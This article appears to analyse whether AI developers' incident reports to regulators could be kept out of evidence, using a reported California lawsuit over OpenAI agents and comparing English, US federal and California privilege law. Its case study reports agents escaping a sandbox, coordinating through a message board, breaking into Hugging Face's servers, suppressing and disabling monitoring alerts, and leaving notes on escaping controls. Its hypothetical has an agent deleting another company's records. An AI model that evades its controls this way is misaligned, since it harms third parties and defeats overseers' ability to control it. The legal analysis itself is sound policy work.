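# Evidentiary Protection for AI Incident Reports to Regulators, and the Exception for Concealment

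## How a candid incident report can become evidence against the developer

Evidentiary protection for AI incident reports is a possible legal rule that would bar courts from using what an AI developer tells a public authority in such a report as evidence against the developer. An incident report describes a safety failure or near miss involving the developer's AI system. The rule would matter most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators usually define these companies by the computing power they use in training, and add duties for those with high revenue or spending.

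A reporting privilege would be a statutory rule that keeps incident reports out of evidence, out of the documents that an opponent can demand, or both. It is modeled on a rule about settlement talks. Courts in many countries refuse to hear what the parties said in a genuine attempt to settle a dispute, because people won't make concessions if they expect them to be used against them at trial. English law calls this the without-prejudice privilege, and it prevents such statements from being used as evidence of liability. A company could abuse a reporting privilege, so most of the difficulty in drafting one is in writing an exception that removes the protection when a company uses the report, or the claim to privilege, to hide or falsify facts. "Sham-concealment exception" is a descriptive label for that rule, not an established doctrine.

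In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents. The state relies both on what OpenAI told it and on what OpenAI allegedly withheld.

### The Hugging Face attack and its legal aftermath

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security holes. It ran the models as agents, programs that pursue a task through many steps on their own. The agents worked inside a sandbox, a computing environment that should have had no open route to the internet. According to OpenAI's later technical report, from July 8 they exploited a flaw in Artifactory, the service that supplied them with software packages, and reached the public internet. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they expected to find material that would help them with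 the test.

Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on July 20 and the next day publicly announced what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press).

U.S. state attorneys general, who can investigate and sue companies, responded within two weeks. Fifteen of them wrote to OpenAI on August 3 (Novaknown, *Alabama Put OpenAI's Agent Escape Under Subpoena*, 2026). They asked the company to preserve its records and to stop testing advanced exploitation until it could show that the work was under control. The demand covered notes that an agent had left itself on escaping its controls, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026). On August 24, the Alabama Attorney General (2026), one of the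 fifteen, announced a subpoena compelling OpenAI to produce documents in an investigation under the state's deceptive trade practices law.

Two days after that, on August 26, OpenAI published its 37-page technical report. No state law had required it to report the attack, since California's statute on frontier developers requires reports only for a narrow class of incidents. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month, a day after news of a widening federal inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued in San Francisco Superior Court.

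In *People v. OpenAI*, California alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a wrong against the community at large, and that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading users and the public about that testing. The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what happened, had published technical and independent reports, and had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

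*California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) covers a newsletter in which Bonta repeated his allegations six days after filing. No court has tested those allegations. A defendant in California has 30 days from service to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer was not yet due in early December.

### What California does with OpenAI's statements

Paragraph 5 of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted to the Attorney General's Office" that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The number supports the argument that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated accident. Paragraph 6 alleges that OpenAI thwarted the state's investigation, among other things by refusing to give detailed information about "the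 full universe of incidents known to the company". The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news item, quotes another passage alleging that the company "failed to substantially comply" with the September subpoena.

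The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", the usual wording for facts a plaintiff does not know at first hand. Pusateri's statement amounts to a general denial and does not specify how many of the 80-odd incidents OpenAI has described to the state, or in what detail.

The alleged admission is less firm than the word "admission" suggests. In paragraph 5, the state paraphrases OpenAI rather than quoting it, and officials have put the figure differently elsewhere. The press release gives it as "at least 80", according to Headwaters Wire, while The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta as saying "80 known incidents". The phrase "lost control" may be the company's or the state's, and it could cover both an agent that made one forbidden web request and a swarm that took over another company's servers. If a judge ever considers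 the number, it will matter a good deal what OpenAI counted and how.

California also draws on OpenAI's public statements. Boone reports that Bonta cites the company's disclosure in early October that agents working inside OpenAI had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, and a research report a month later in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The state also alleges that around 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had allowed to examine the agents' behavior, had published the same figures in August.

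Parts of the technical report would help a plaintiff. OpenAI writes that agents had gained internet access through Artifactory by May 26, and that around the same time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network scanning. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and advised that the run could continue. On July 5 they found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. OpenAI took the server offline, changed its defenses and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7. The agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI adds that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

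California's theory is that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks. The state's lawyers may or may not have taken that from the technical report, but its entries for June 27 and July 7 are directly relevant. The same pages could also help the defense, because they show that within two days of the July 5 alert, OpenAI had revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes it knew to be vulnerable and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker.

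The law of evidence, however, treats passages that help the developer differently from passages that harm it. The hearsay rule generally excludes an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its content is true. A party's own statement is exempt when the opponent offers it, in California under section 1220 of the Evidence Code. So the state can offer OpenAI's account of June 27 as proof of what happened that day. OpenAI cannot use the same exemption to prove its own diligence and will ordinarily have to call the people who did the work. The admission does not bind OpenAI, which can explain or contradict it at trial, but it gives the state evidence it would otherwise have to find elsewhere.

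### Candor creates evidence, and protection can shelter silence

Under these rules, a company that gives a regulator a count of its failures also gives it evidence that they happened. If the company leaves out the details, it also risks being accused of concealment. A lawyer advising the next developer will see that the cautious course is to give neither the count nor the details until someone compels the company to. By then, other companies may have lost months in which they could have checked their own systems for the same weakness.

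The OpenAI case is weak evidence that this fear governs what companies do. OpenAI published its 37 pages even though fifteen states had told it to preserve evidence more than three weeks earlier and Alabama had subpoenaed it two days earlier. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in, so OpenAI could not keep the attack quiet and had good reason to publish its own account. A harder test is an incident that only the developer knows about, as most of the 80-odd losses of control may have been until OpenAI mentioned them. If OpenAI did hold back details of those incidents, fear of liability is only one possible explanation. Some details would expose security weaknesses that it had not yet repaired, and others concern third parties, one of which appears in the technical report only as "Organization 1".

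If a reporting privilege had covered what OpenAI told the Attorney General's office, California could not have used the 80 incidents as evidence unless it could prove them some other way. It would have kept nearly everything else, since no privilege for reports to regulators covers what a company has posted on its own website, and much of what the state cites is public in this way. A privilege would therefore mainly affect a fairly small set of communications, though perhaps the most valuable ones, because they concern incidents that nobody outside the company has seen.

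With the same privilege in place, OpenAI might have told the state more. It might also have put every damaging detail into its report and then declined to discuss those details anywhere else, claiming they were now privileged. If the report had been false or incomplete, the state would have had trouble proving it. To prove that a company withheld forty incidents from a report, the state has to show the court the report, and a privilege without an exception would keep the report out of evidence.

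In its claim under the Unfair Competition Law, California alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that its tests ran under strict control and constant oversight. Those assurances are themselves the alleged wrong, rather than evidence of another one. A legislature might reasonably prevent a truthful account of a failure from being used in a lawsuit over that failure, but protecting a false account from a lawsuit over its falsehood would allow companies to lie to regulators.

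### The concepts a drafter needs

Evidence is admissible if a court may consider it. Discovery, which English lawyers call disclosure, is the stage of a lawsuit at which one side can compel the other to hand over documents. In American federal courts and in California's, a party can generally demand inadmissible documents if they may lead to admissible evidence. For example, a judge might order OpenAI to hand over a draft incident report and later refuse to admit it at trial, but the plaintiff could still question every engineer named in it. An investigative subpoena like Bonta's can be used before any lawsuit exists. A statute that only makes incident reports inadmissible does not prevent discovery or investigative subpoenas.

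A duty of confidentiality bars the person who receives information from passing it on, while a privilege lets its holder refuse to produce the information in court or stops the court from hearing it. If the Attorney General's office had promised to keep a list of the 80 incidents out of the press, a Hugging Face customer with its own lawsuit could still have asked a judge to order OpenAI to produce its copy, and the promise by itself would not have stopped the judge. Conversely, a newspaper could print a leaked report that a court must still ignore. Developers that ask for "protection" may mean either, and officials who offer it do not always specify which.

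A company can waive a privilege, or lose it through its own conduct, such as by showing the document to others or relying on it in court. OpenAI says in its technical report that outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, assisted its lawyers. If CrowdStrike wrote an analysis for those lawyers, OpenAI could probably resist handing it over. If OpenAI then gave the analysis to California to show good faith, Hugging Face's lawyers could argue that it had given up the privilege against everyone, and most US federal appeals courts that have considered that argument have accepted it. A company can therefore lose protection it already had by basing an incident report on legal advice, so careful companies have reason to report less unless the statute provides otherwise.

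Derivative use means using a protected statement to find other evidence, then using that evidence against whoever made the statement. Imagine that OpenAI had disclosed only in a privileged report that staff decided on June 27 to let the test run continue. An investigator reads the report, finds out who was on call that night, takes their testimony and offers it at trial without mentioning the report. A privilege that covers only the report allows this. If the privilege also covers derivative use, the state may have to show that it would have found those employees anyway, and a company could weaken a future case against it by reporting early and disclosing everything.

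All of these involve the difference between a fact and a statement about it. A privilege ordinarily protects only the statement. The US Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that a client may refuse to reveal what it told its lawyer, but may not refuse to reveal a fact merely because it also told the lawyer. By the same reasoning, pre-existing material stays available, meaning logs, messages, test results and other records that exist whether or not anyone files a report.

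For example, there are conflicting accounts of how OpenAI discovered the attack. California alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. In the technical report, OpenAI describes an alert from its own monitoring tool on July 19, an investigation, and a message to Hugging Face on July 20, after its staff had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Even if all of those statements were privileged, a court could still work out who told whom from the time of the alert in OpenAI's logs and the message in both companies' mailboxes.

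The count of 80 incidents is harder to separate into fact and analysis. The events presumably left records, but the number exists only because someone at OpenAI reviewed those records and decided which events amounted to a loss of control. A state that could not use the number would have to obtain the logs and repeat the review with fewer people who understand the systems, and the company would have little reason to help. The raw record of an AI incident may consist of enormous quantities of agent activity, so a privilege limited to the company's analysis may still cover most of what makes the facts usable.

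### The drafter's questions

Anyone drafting a reporting privilege has to start with existing law, because a new rule is unnecessary if the settlement privilege or a current reporting statute already covers the case. When OpenAI told the Attorney General's office about the 80 incidents, the office was investigating the company and would soon sue it. There is a fairly definite legal answer to whether that was enough like a negotiation for the settlement rules to apply.

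If existing law falls short, the drafter must choose what to protect. In OpenAI's case, the options include the incident count, the company's explanation of each incident, and the underlying logs. The drafter must also choose which uses to bar, such as a penalty action by the state that received the report, a damages claim by Hugging Face, or an investigation in Alabama. A California statute could not by itself control what an Alabama court admits.

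Drafters can write the exception for concealment only after those limits are fixed, because its wording depends on what protection a developer could lose. The exception has to distinguish a report that was wrong because engineers did not yet understand the incident from one that someone deliberately made wrong. It also has to specify whether a refusal to supply details, of the kind California alleges, counts as concealment. The last step is to decide how to enforce the exception. A judge can read disputed documents in private before deciding whether the other side may see them (in camera inspection), but will do so only if someone has grounds to suspect that the report is false, and the people best placed to know usually work for the company that wrote it.

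## Testing whether settlement privilege already covers a report to a regulator

OpenAI gave California its count of 80 incidents during an investigation, but that timing alone doesn't make the settlement rules apply. A company that answers an investigator's questions, or files a report because the law requires one, is usually not trying to settle a dispute. English law is a better starting point because an English judge has ruled directly on talks between a company and its regulator.

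### The English rule and its conditions

Courts justify the without-prejudice rule on two grounds, public policy and implied agreement. In *Cutts v Head* (1984), Lord Justice Oliver gave the usual statement of the policy, which is that the law should encourage people to settle. He extended the protection to a party's failure to answer an offer. The implied agreement is that neither side will use the negotiations as evidence, a promise that courts read into the negotiations. The law firm HSF Kramer (2009) explains that the policy ground protects whoever writes the opening letter, before the other side has agreed to anything, and helps to stop outsiders from using the negotiations. The agreement matters more between the parties once negotiations have started.

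The leading case on outsiders to a settlement is the House of Lords' *Rush & Tompkins Ltd. v. Greater London Council* (1989). Rush & Tompkins, a building contractor, had settled with the council for £1.2 million over a housing estate. Its subcontractor, Carey, was claiming about £150,000. Rush & Tompkins had stated in its pleadings that the council valued Carey's claim at roughly £10,000 at most. Carey suspected that the settlement letters contained a much higher figure and asked to see them. The Court of Appeal ordered Rush & Tompkins to produce the letters, reasoning that the protection was no longer needed once the parties had settled.

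The House of Lords reversed that order. Lord Griffiths observed that a contractor may concede a point to settle a modest claim but would never concede the same point when facing a far larger one. It would stop making such concessions if the next claimant could use them. The rule therefore keeps admissions made in a genuine attempt to settle out of any later litigation connected with the same subject matter, including litigation brought by someone who took no part in the talks. It also protects the letters from disclosure.

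An AI developer is in much the same position as that contractor. One escaped agent can lead to claims from a regulator, the company it broke into and that company's customers. An admission that does the developer little harm in talks with the regulator could decide a much larger claim for damages.

The rule applies only where there is a dispute, but nobody needs to have sued. *Barnetson v Framlington* (2007) concerned talks with an employee about the end of his contract, before any litigation. The Court of Appeal considered whether the parties "contemplated or might reasonably have contemplated litigation if they could not agree", a test quoted in *Without prejudice privilege and negotiations long before litigation* (2007). According to New Law Journal's *Civil evidence* (2007), a claim to the privilege cannot depend on dates alone, and the court looked instead at how closely the talks related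 to the subject of the later case.

After a serious incident, a developer can meet this test easily. A company that learns its agents have broken into someone else's servers can reasonably expect litigation the same day. The test is harder to meet after a near miss that harmed nobody, because there may be no one with a claim. A dispute that arises a year later does not protect the earlier letters, as Eileen O'Grady notes in a summary of the first-instance ruling in *Avonwick v Webinvest* (2014).

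Most incident reports would fail the other condition, that the parties must be trying to settle the dispute. A contrasting case is the House of Lords' decision in *Bradford & Bingley plc v Rashid* (2006). A lender had sold Mr. Rashid's mortgaged property for less than he owed. An advice center wrote in 2001 that he could not yet pay the "outstanding balance", and a second letter offered £500 to close the matter. When the lender eventually sued, Rashid argued that it had waited too long. English law restarts the limitation period when a debtor acknowledges a debt in writing, so the lender needed the letters as evidence.

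All five judges let the lender use the letters. The majority of three did so because Rashid had never disputed that he owed the money. In Estates Gazette's summary of their reasoning, letters meant only to discuss how to repay an admitted liability are not an attempt to settle a disputed one. A candid incident report resembles Rashid's letters, because a developer that writes to a regulator "our agents did this, and here is how" admits something without giving up a contested point in return for anything.

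The other two judges disagreed about whether facts admitted in real negotiations are protected. Lord Hope followed Scottish cases in which a clear statement of fact remains usable even in a letter marked "without prejudice". In one of them, *Watson-Towers v McPhail* (1986), a letter offering to settle a claim for unpaid metal included a schedule of the plates still in stock, and the judge admitted the schedule. Lord Hoffmann thought this went too far for England, since negotiators would have to preface everything with a disclaimer that they were admitting facts only hypothetically. If a developer attached a schedule of 80 incidents to a settlement offer, a Scottish court could well treat the schedule as evidence, while an English court would be reluctant to separate it from the offer.

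A developer and a regulator could also try to create the protection by agreement. In *Avonwick*, the Court of Appeal accepted that parties can extend the rule to communications that would not normally qualify, even where no dispute exists, if they agree to do so for valuable consideration. *Court of Appeal explores ambit of the without prejudice rule* (Rowan and Sharples, 2014) adds that it is unclear how far parties can extend it. The borrower in *Avonwick* still lost, because it had not disputed the debt when solicitors on both sides helped to draft letters about restructuring its loan, and the court found that the letters' heading, "Without Prejudice & Subject to Contract", did not amount to an agreement about evidence.

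Even a properly drafted agreement might do little to protect the developer against outsiders. A company whose servers had been attacked would not have signed it, and could argue that only public policy can keep relevant evidence from someone who never consented. If that argument succeeded, the developer would have to rely on the policy ground, which requires a dispute and an attempt to settle it.

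### Property Alliance Group v Royal Bank of Scotland

In *Property Alliance Group Ltd v The Royal Bank of Scotland Plc* (2015), the High Court held that a company could withhold "without prejudice" communications with a regulator in a civil case. According to *High Court finds "without prejudice" communications with a regulator can be withheld* (Given, 2015), no court had previously held this.

Property Alliance Group (PAG), a property developer, bought four interest rate swaps from Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) between 2004 and 2008. Payments under the swaps depended on the sterling version of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate calculated from figures submitted by a panel of banks that included RBS. RBS later admitted misconduct over the yen and Swiss franc versions of the rate but denied manipulating sterling LIBOR. PAG sued, arguing that by selling swaps tied to LIBOR the bank had implicitly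 represented that it was not rigging the rate.

The Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, had opened a formal investigation of RBS in October 2011. The investigation ended in February 2013 with a settlement, a penalty of £87.5 million and a published decision called a Final Notice. PAG wanted to see what the bank and the regulator had written to each other while negotiating the notice in December 2012 and January 2013. The documents were marked "without prejudice". The regulator's successor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), supported the bank's refusal to produce them.

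PAG argued that the rule did not apply in this setting at all, because settling with a regulator is very different from two litigants striking a bargain. A Final Notice is a decision by a public authority, and the company merely accepts its terms. A published scale offers a discount of up to 30% for settling early, so firms already have a strong reason to talk. They also have a duty to deal openly with the regulator, which may act on whatever it learns or pass it on.

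Mr Justice Birss rejected the argument, mainly because the process could end in litigation. A firm that disputes the regulator's decision can take it to the Upper Tribunal, where the two sides argue the case before judges, so there was a dispute to settle. He accepted that frank discussion makes settlement more likely even when the discount is fixed, and that the public benefits when a regulator finishes a case early, since customers may learn of their own claims in time to bring them. There was also an implied agreement. In its enforcement guide, the FCA undertook not to rely on admissions made in settlement talks if the case later went to its decision committee or the tribunal, and its staff used the "without prejudice" label. Birss J thought that this protection would be of little use if outsiders could obtain the same admissions in a civil suit.

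His answer to the point about openness is the most important part of the judgment for incident reporting. RBS had handed over millions of pages in the investigation, and the settlement talks ran alongside it. He compared this to an ordinary lawsuit, in which the parties exchange their formal cases and documents while their lawyers negotiate separately. RBS could meet its duty to be open through the investigation and still keep the negotiations confidential. An incident report would normally be part of the investigation, so the ruling does not protect it.

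Birss J also described the right as analogous to the without-prejudice rule, with some differences. One is that the regulator may follow up new problems it learns about in the talks. An AI company that mentioned a second escaped agent while negotiating over the first could therefore expect an investigation into the second.

RBS then lost the protection because of one sentence in its defense, which said that "there have been no regulatory findings of misconduct" in connection with sterling LIBOR. The statement was true, and PAG had referred to the regulator's findings first. But RBS admitted the findings against it, so PAG's reference to them put nothing in dispute, whereas RBS used the absence of a sterling finding to support its denial. The judge rejected as "unreal" its lawyers' description of this as a "mere mention".

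The Final Notice came from a settlement rather than the full decision process, and the communications behind it could have been incomplete, mistaken or misleading. A reader might still take its omission of sterling as an acquittal. PAG had drawn on *Kaufmann v Credit Lyonnais* (1995), in which Arden J refused to shield a whole class of communications with a regulator, partly because a firm might have written them to mislead. Birss J considered this PAG's best point. He did not think it defeated the protection altogether, but he held that a firm cannot maintain the protection once it has put the basis of the Final Notice in issue before a court. The regulator had no separate right to object, and he ordered RBS to let PAG inspect the documents after a four-week grace period.

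PAG had to show only that RBS had relied on the outcome, not that it had lied to anyone. Birss J declined to infer that the letters contained further confessions. If a developer settled with a regulator and later told a court that the regulator had found no fault with its monitoring, the other side could ask to see the negotiations on the same basis. A press release making the same claim might be safe, since Birss J said he was not concerned with public statements about a Final Notice.

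The Court of Appeal never reviewed the decision. Simmons & Simmons' *PAG v RBS* (2016) records that the appeal had been removed from the court's list by May of that year, so it remains a ruling by a single High Court judge, which other High Court judges usually follow but don't have to. The FCA has also replaced the guide that Birss J analyzed. Section 2.9 of the FCA's *The Enforcement Guide* (2025) now covers settlement, and a firm arguing implied agreement today would need to rely on that text and on how the FCA marked its drafts.

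### Rule 408 and California's section 1152

In US federal courts, Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a party from using a settlement offer, or a statement made during compromise negotiations, to prove or disprove the validity or amount of a disputed claim or to impeach a witness by showing an inconsistency. As in England, there must be a dispute, and federal appeals courts have set different thresholds for what counts as one. In *Affiliated Manufacturers v. Alcoa* (1995), the Third Circuit found that a clear difference of opinion over invoices was enough. In *Big O Tire Dealers v. Goodyear* (1977), the Tenth Circuit treated letters about a contested trademark as ordinary business communications because the discussions had not reached the point of threatened litigation.

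Rule 408 has an exception for negotiations with regulators. If the negotiations concerned a claim by a public office using its regulatory, investigative or enforcement authority, prosecutors in a later criminal case can use what the company said, but not the settlement offer itself. The committee that drafted the exception, which took effect in 2006, reasoned that anyone who makes a statement to government agents should expect it to be used in a prosecution, and can ask for a promise of protection beforehand. The exception is a serious risk for an AI developer whose agents have broken into other companies' computers, because unauthorized access to a computer can be a federal crime. If the developer's lawyers conceded a fact to a civil regulator to reduce a fine, a prosecutor could later present that concession to a jury.

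The rule also bars only certain uses of the evidence. A court may admit it for other purposes, and the rule's examples are proving a witness's bias, answering an accusation of undue delay and proving an effort to obstruct a criminal investigation. A court may also admit it to prove knowledge. In *United States v. Austin* (1995), the Seventh Circuit let prosecutors use an art dealer's earlier settlement with the Federal Trade Commission to show that he was on notice that prints he sold were forgeries. If a developer settles over one escape and then has another, an opponent could likewise offer the first settlement to prove that the developer knew its test environment could fail.

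Federal courts disagree about whether settlement talks are also protected from discovery. The Sixth Circuit held that they are in *Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co. v. Chiles Power Supply* (2003). The court thought that parties need secrecy to negotiate, and that what they say is often posturing and so of doubtful value as evidence. The Federal Circuit declined to recognize the privilege in *In re MSTG* (2012), a patent case. It reasoned that Congress had addressed settlement talks in Rule 408 but limited only their admissibility, that the states had reached no consensus, and that judges could already limit intrusive requests under the ordinary discovery rules. Outside the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, a company that confides in a regulator during settlement talks should assume that a private plaintiff may obtain its letters, even if they are inadmissible at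 trial.

California is suing OpenAI in state court, where section 1152 of the California Evidence Code applies instead of Rule 408. Section 1152 bars the use of certain offers to prove liability for a loss. It covers offers of money or "any other thing, act, or service", made in compromise or "from humanitarian motives", to someone who has suffered loss or damage or claims to have. Statements made in negotiating such an offer are also inadmissible for that purpose. The section does not apply when a creditor uses a debtor's promise to pay an existing debt to prove that the debt has revived, which is close to the result in *Rashid*.

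The wording of section 1152 does not fit a regulator very well, because it describes a wrongdoer and a victim, and a state that seeks civil penalties has not necessarily lost anything. A court might still read the section generously, since the reason for encouraging settlement is the same. A demand for repayment to consumers comes closer to the text. The California Court of Appeal also explained in *Covell v. Superior Court* (1984) that section 1152 does not make settlement offers privileged, although a judge may refuse discovery that seems unlikely to lead to admissible evidence.

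If OpenAI gave the count of 80 incidents in answer to the state's questions, section 1152 does not cover it, because OpenAI was not offering the state anything. If its lawyers gave the number while proposing settlement terms, they would have a respectable argument for excluding it, but they would still have to persuade the judge that a penalty claim by the state is the kind of loss the section describes.

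### The weakness of a privilege for self-criticism

A company that the settlement rules don't protect might instead claim the self-critical analysis privilege, which would protect its honest internal review. The privilege comes from *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970). After a patient's death, a federal judge in Washington refused to let the estate see the minutes of staff meetings at which doctors had reviewed the case. He reasoned that doctors would stop criticizing one another's work if their comments could be used in a malpractice suit. The same argument applies easily to engineers discussing why an agent escaped, and companies in many industries have tried to use it.

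Attempts to establish a privilege for self-critical analysis have had little success. The US Supreme Court refused to create a privilege for academic peer review in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), although the university warned that reviewers would become less candid. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit ordered a shipping company to produce its routine safety reviews because it thought companies have ample reason to look for hazards even if the results are disclosed. The privilege is weaker still against the government. The D.C. Circuit observed in *FTC v. TRW* (1980) that courts had consistently refused it when a government agency sought the documents.

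In California, the Court of Appeal rejected the self-critical analysis privilege altogether in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996), because section 911 of the Evidence Code leaves the creation of privileges to the legislature. Even courts willing to consider the privilege generally require the company to have kept its analysis confidential, which is hard to show once it has sent the analysis to a regulator. Hospitals now rely mostly on state statutes that protect peer review.

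### Three documents from one incident

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test, breaks into a logistics company's servers and deletes shipping records. The developer sends three documents to its regulator over the next eight months, and its lawyers mark each one "without prejudice".

The first is a notice that a statute requires within 72 hours. It gives the time of the break-in, the model involved and the name of the company affected. In the fifth week, the developer sends a root-cause letter that nobody has demanded, explaining that an engineer switched off a network filter to fix a fault and forgot to restore it, and that the on-call team closed two alerts without investigating them. In the eighth month, after the regulator announces that it will seek a $5 million penalty, the developer's lawyers send a penalty letter offering $2 million and an outside audit. They accept, for the purposes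 of the offer, that the team should have stopped the test after the first alert.

| Document | English without-prejudice rule | Federal Rule 408 | California section 1152 | Self-critical analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72-hour notice | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Root-cause letter | Protected only if it was part of settlement talks, or perhaps by agreement | Protected only if it was part of negotiations over a disputed claim | Not protected without an offer | Arguable in a few federal courts, but weak once sent to a regulator |
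| Penalty letter | Protected, including against outsiders, unless the developer relies on the outcome in court | Protected as proof of the disputed claim, but its statements are usable in a criminal case | Uncertain where the state seeks only penalties | Not relevant |

Settlement privilege does not cover the 72-hour notice, even though litigation was foreseeable from the first day, because the developer wrote it to comply with a statute and offered no compromise. Protecting the notice also would not serve the policy behind the settlement rules, which is to encourage concessions that people are free to withhold.

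In England, whether settlement privilege covers the root-cause letter depends on why it was written. In *Rabin v Mendoza* (1954), a firm of surveyors accused of negligence met the claimants' solicitor and agreed to find out whether insurance could solve the problem. They commissioned a report for that purpose, and the court protected it because it was made solely for the negotiations. In *Mornington 2000 LLP v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* (2025), the High Court did not protect an audit report commissioned in the context of settlement talks. The law firm Reed Smith explains that there was no express agreement to keep the report without prejudice and that the judge could not find an implied one. A developer that wants to rely on *Rabin* should therefore get the regulator's written agreement before its engineers begin the analysis. Five weeks after this incident, no one has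 proposed a settlement, so the letter is a voluntary admission.

The letter would be just as unprotected in an American court. Federal Rule 408 requires a disputed claim and an attempt to compromise it, and the letter contains neither. Under section 1152, if the developer had instead written to the logistics company, offered to restore the deleted records, and explained the filter while discussing that offer, the explanation would be inadmissible to prove the developer's liability for the loss. The same explanation is admissible when it is sent to the regulator without an offer.

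The penalty letter is the only one of the three that the settlement rules were designed for. In England, the *Property Alliance* ruling would cover it if the AI regulator's procedure resembled the FCA's, with settlement talks that both sides treat as confidential and a tribunal to hear the case if the talks fail. Under *Rush & Tompkins*, the logistics company could not obtain the letter. In a US federal court, the logistics company could not use the concession about the first alert to prove that the developer was at fault, at least if the court treated its claim as part of the same dispute. It might still obtain the letter in discovery and then question the on-call team. A prosecutor could quote the concession directly.

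Heading the documents "without prejudice" makes little difference. Lord Griffiths remarked in *Rush & Tompkins* that a competent solicitor will always use the phrase in negotiations, but that the protection does not depend on it, so in England the penalty letter would be just as safe without it. Clyde & Co's *The Interplay of Disclosure and Privilege* (2025) likewise states that protection depends on the substance of a communication, not its label. The words may help as evidence that both sides thought they were negotiating. On the 72-hour notice, a judge might read them as only a reservation of rights, as the Court of Appeal did in *Avonwick*.

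The closed alerts appear in both the root-cause letter of the fifth week and the penalty letter of the eighth month. Protecting the later letter does little for the developer, because a plaintiff can use the earlier one. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the developer to file the bare notice and save the explanation for settlement talks.

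## What AI incident-reporting laws protect now

California law already lets a frontier developer follow that advice. SB 53, the state's statute on frontier AI, requires four things in an incident report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. A developer could fit all of this on half a page without mentioning a disabled filter or closed alerts. SB 53 exempts the report from public-records requests, such as those filed by journalists, but does not prevent plaintiffs from obtaining it.

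New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect on January 1, 2027, closely resemble SB 53. The European Union's AI Act requires officials to keep information from developers confidential. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would set up a confidential federal filing system. Another House bill, Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would go further by creating a true reporting privilege.

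| Law or bill | What developers must report | Deadline | Exempt from public-records requests? | Barred from evidence or discovery? | If the report is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Critical safety incidents, mostly those involving injury, death or catastrophic harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | No | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers, if the falsehood concerns catastrophic risk |
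| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Officials owe confidentiality, subject to EU rules on access to documents | No | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Dangerous behavior, dangerous capabilities and some near misses | 7 days | Yes | Yes, both | Up to $2 million per violation, with each day counted separately |
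| FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026 text) | Critical safety incidents, including loss of control without injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No express exemption for incident reports | No | General federal law on false statements; up to $1 million a day for breach of the reporting duty |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (Business and Professions Code section 22757.13, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to, so an honest report that later proves wrong can stay on file uncorrected.

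Subdivision (f) exempts the reports from the California Public Records Act. The section has no provision on evidence, discovery or waiver, and the Public Records Act leaves litigants' discovery rights intact. An SB 53 report is therefore confidential but admissible. If an AI agent damaged a company's servers, the company could obtain the developer's copy of the report and use it at trial. The state could try to withhold its own copy under section 1040 of the Evidence Code, which lets public bodies protect some information they receive in confidence. But only the state can claim that privilege, and an Attorney General who wants to use the report has no reason to.

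Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, so a developer's likeliest opponent will probably have read its report. Subdivision (e) lets the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but the section does not limit what a recipient may do with a report.

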